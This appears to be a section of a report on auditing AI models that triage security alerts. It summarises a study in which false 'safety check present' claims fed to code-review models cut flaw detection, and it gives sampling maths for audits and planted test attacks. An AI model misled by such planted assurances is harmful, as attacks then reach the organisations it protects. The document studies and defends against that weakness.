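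Reviewing is slow, so teams may be tempted to give the job to another model. *Trusting the Tool* tested a similar use of models by asking eleven model configurations whether functions written in C or C++ contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a program that analyses code. In some cases the researchers had added a false claim that a safety check was present, and in others a false claim that one was missing. A model could disprove most of these claims by reading the function's code.

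False assurances lowered the share of flaws that models found by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes, while false alarms never lowered accuracy significantly. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances, probably because an alarm leads the model to look for the missing check, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking. Microsoft's analysts made the same kind of mistake. A second model given the finding "no sign of an attack" also receives an assurance, so it may perform worst on the findings that the SOC most needs reviewed.

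Presenting assurances in the prompt as claims to verify didn't reliably help deepseek-chat. Its accuracy on functions with false assurances rose from 64% to 82%, but on a new set of functions it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance.

Moving the check into a separate request worked better. The model first compared the claims with the code, without judging the function, and the reviewer then saw which claims the code contradicted. In a test on 141 flawed functions with false assurances, this raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for deepseek-chat and from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, though the qwen-plus gain could again be chance.

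Even with this check, deepseek-chat missed a third of the flaws. The study didn't compare the models with human reviewers, and it didn't include Claude, GPT or Gemini models. The reviewing model also had access to the code needed to disprove a false claim. A SOC can't offer that advantage, because the second model in an investigation usually starts with whatever the first one collected.

A second model is therefore a reasonable way to check whether each cited record supports the claim it is cited for, especially if it does this as a separate step before any verdict. A person is still needed to check facts that nobody has recorded, such as Ana's cancelled trip.

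### Auditing the alerts that a model closed

All these checks apply to individual answers. To find out how often its system misses attacks, a team also has to look again at alerts that the system closed. Suppose that four in every 10,000 closed alerts are missed attacks, as in the earlier example. An auditor who picks n alerts at random has this chance of finding none of them:

chance of finding none = (1 − 0.0004)ⁿ

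To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs to get this down to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9996 ≈ 7,490

Reading roughly 7,500 alerts at twenty minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Finding one missed attack would also be little help in estimating how many others there are.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and comes from a much larger pool. If there are only 10,000 closed alerts and four are attacks, a sample of about 5,300 is enough, because the auditor never picks the same alert twice.

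It also assumes that the auditor recognises every attack. Auditors who did as well as Microsoft's control group, which caught 83% of the phishing emails that the agent had called safe, would need about 9,000 alerts. Auditors who could see the agent's "safe" label and caught only 54% would need about 13,900. Auditors should therefore work without seeing the model's verdict.

A team can review fewer alerts by concentrating on those the model is more likely to have closed by mistake. In the triage tests, alerts that GPT-4.1 closed after its searches returned nothing were about twice as likely to be attacks as the others it closed. If that held elsewhere, a team sampling from this group would need to check only about half as many alerts to find the same number of missed attacks. The team should still check some of the other alerts to find other kinds of error.

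### Planting attacks with known answers

It is much cheaper to give the system attacks that the team already knows about. Suppose the system misses 40% of attacks and the team plants 20. The chance that it catches all of them is:

0.6²⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 27,000

The test would almost certainly expose the problem, and the system would miss eight of the 20 attacks on average. If it missed eight, its true miss rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so 20 attacks are too few to measure the rate precisely.

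A system can also catch all 20 attacks in a test and still miss some in real use. A system that misses 14% of attacks has about a 5% chance of catching all 20, and one that misses 3% has about a 54% chance.

These figures depend on three assumptions:

- The planted attacks are as hard to recognise as real ones.
- The system can't tell that they are tests.
- Each one is a separate test. Twenty alerts from the same website scan would be closer to one test than to 20.

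The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. Canale's full system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were written for, but only 17% of other types. A team that plants only the attacks it had in mind when it wrote its rules could therefore overestimate how well its system detects other attacks. People who didn't build the system should plant some of the test attacks.

Past incidents are another source of known answers, but an organization may not have many. Hahn and colleagues couldn't test their tool against a large collection of finished cases because formal root cause reports were rare at the company they studied. Public tests can help at first. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, for example, offers 25 incident scenarios and 135 alert-triage tasks. However, a newer model may have been trained on a public test, and public tests don't cover an organization's own systems.

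Canale proposes running simulated attacks every night and raising an alarm if any result is much worse than usual. In a trial with one new simulated period, all results stayed within the normal range, so the method raised no false alarm. The trial doesn't show whether the method would detect a model that had got worse. The study also didn't test the method's value in a live SOC.

### When nobody has time to review

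The best argument against these checks is that people can't review every alert and miss attacks among those they do review. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two thirds of SOC teams can't keep up. Many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated, so attacks among those go unnoticed however good the analysts are.

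A rough calculation shows how strong this argument is. Suppose people read half of the alerts and miss 18% of the attacks among them, as the control group did in Microsoft's trial. Suppose also that a model misses 40% of attacks, and that analysts recognise 88% of those it passes on. The model and analysts together then miss 1 − 0.60 × 0.88 ≈ 47%. If attacks are spread evenly across the alerts, the shares of missed attacks are:

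- people read half, and nobody reads the rest: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 100% = 59%
- people read half, and the model screens the rest: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 47% ≈ 33%
- the model screens everything: 47%

The rates come from different tests, and the calculation ignores the extra work from the model's false alarms. Still, a model that misses 40% of attacks would help considerably if it screened the alerts that nobody reads, but it would do harm if the team also let it close the alerts that people used to read. The case for human review is therefore strongest for the alerts people already have time to investigate.

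If a much better model, with AIDA's 3% miss rate, screened every alert, about 15% of attacks would go undetected, compared with 18% if people read every alert themselves. But AIDA achieved that rate on a test that two simple rules could beat, so a team might not get the same result.

A security team can use planted attacks to test whether the model and analysts together do better than people alone. For that, the model has to miss fewer than about 7% of attacks. If the model catches 42 separate planted attacks without a miss, the team can be 95% confident that the model meets that standard for attacks of that kind. The team should also plant attacks among the alerts that people read, because its own analysts may miss more or less than 18% of attacks.
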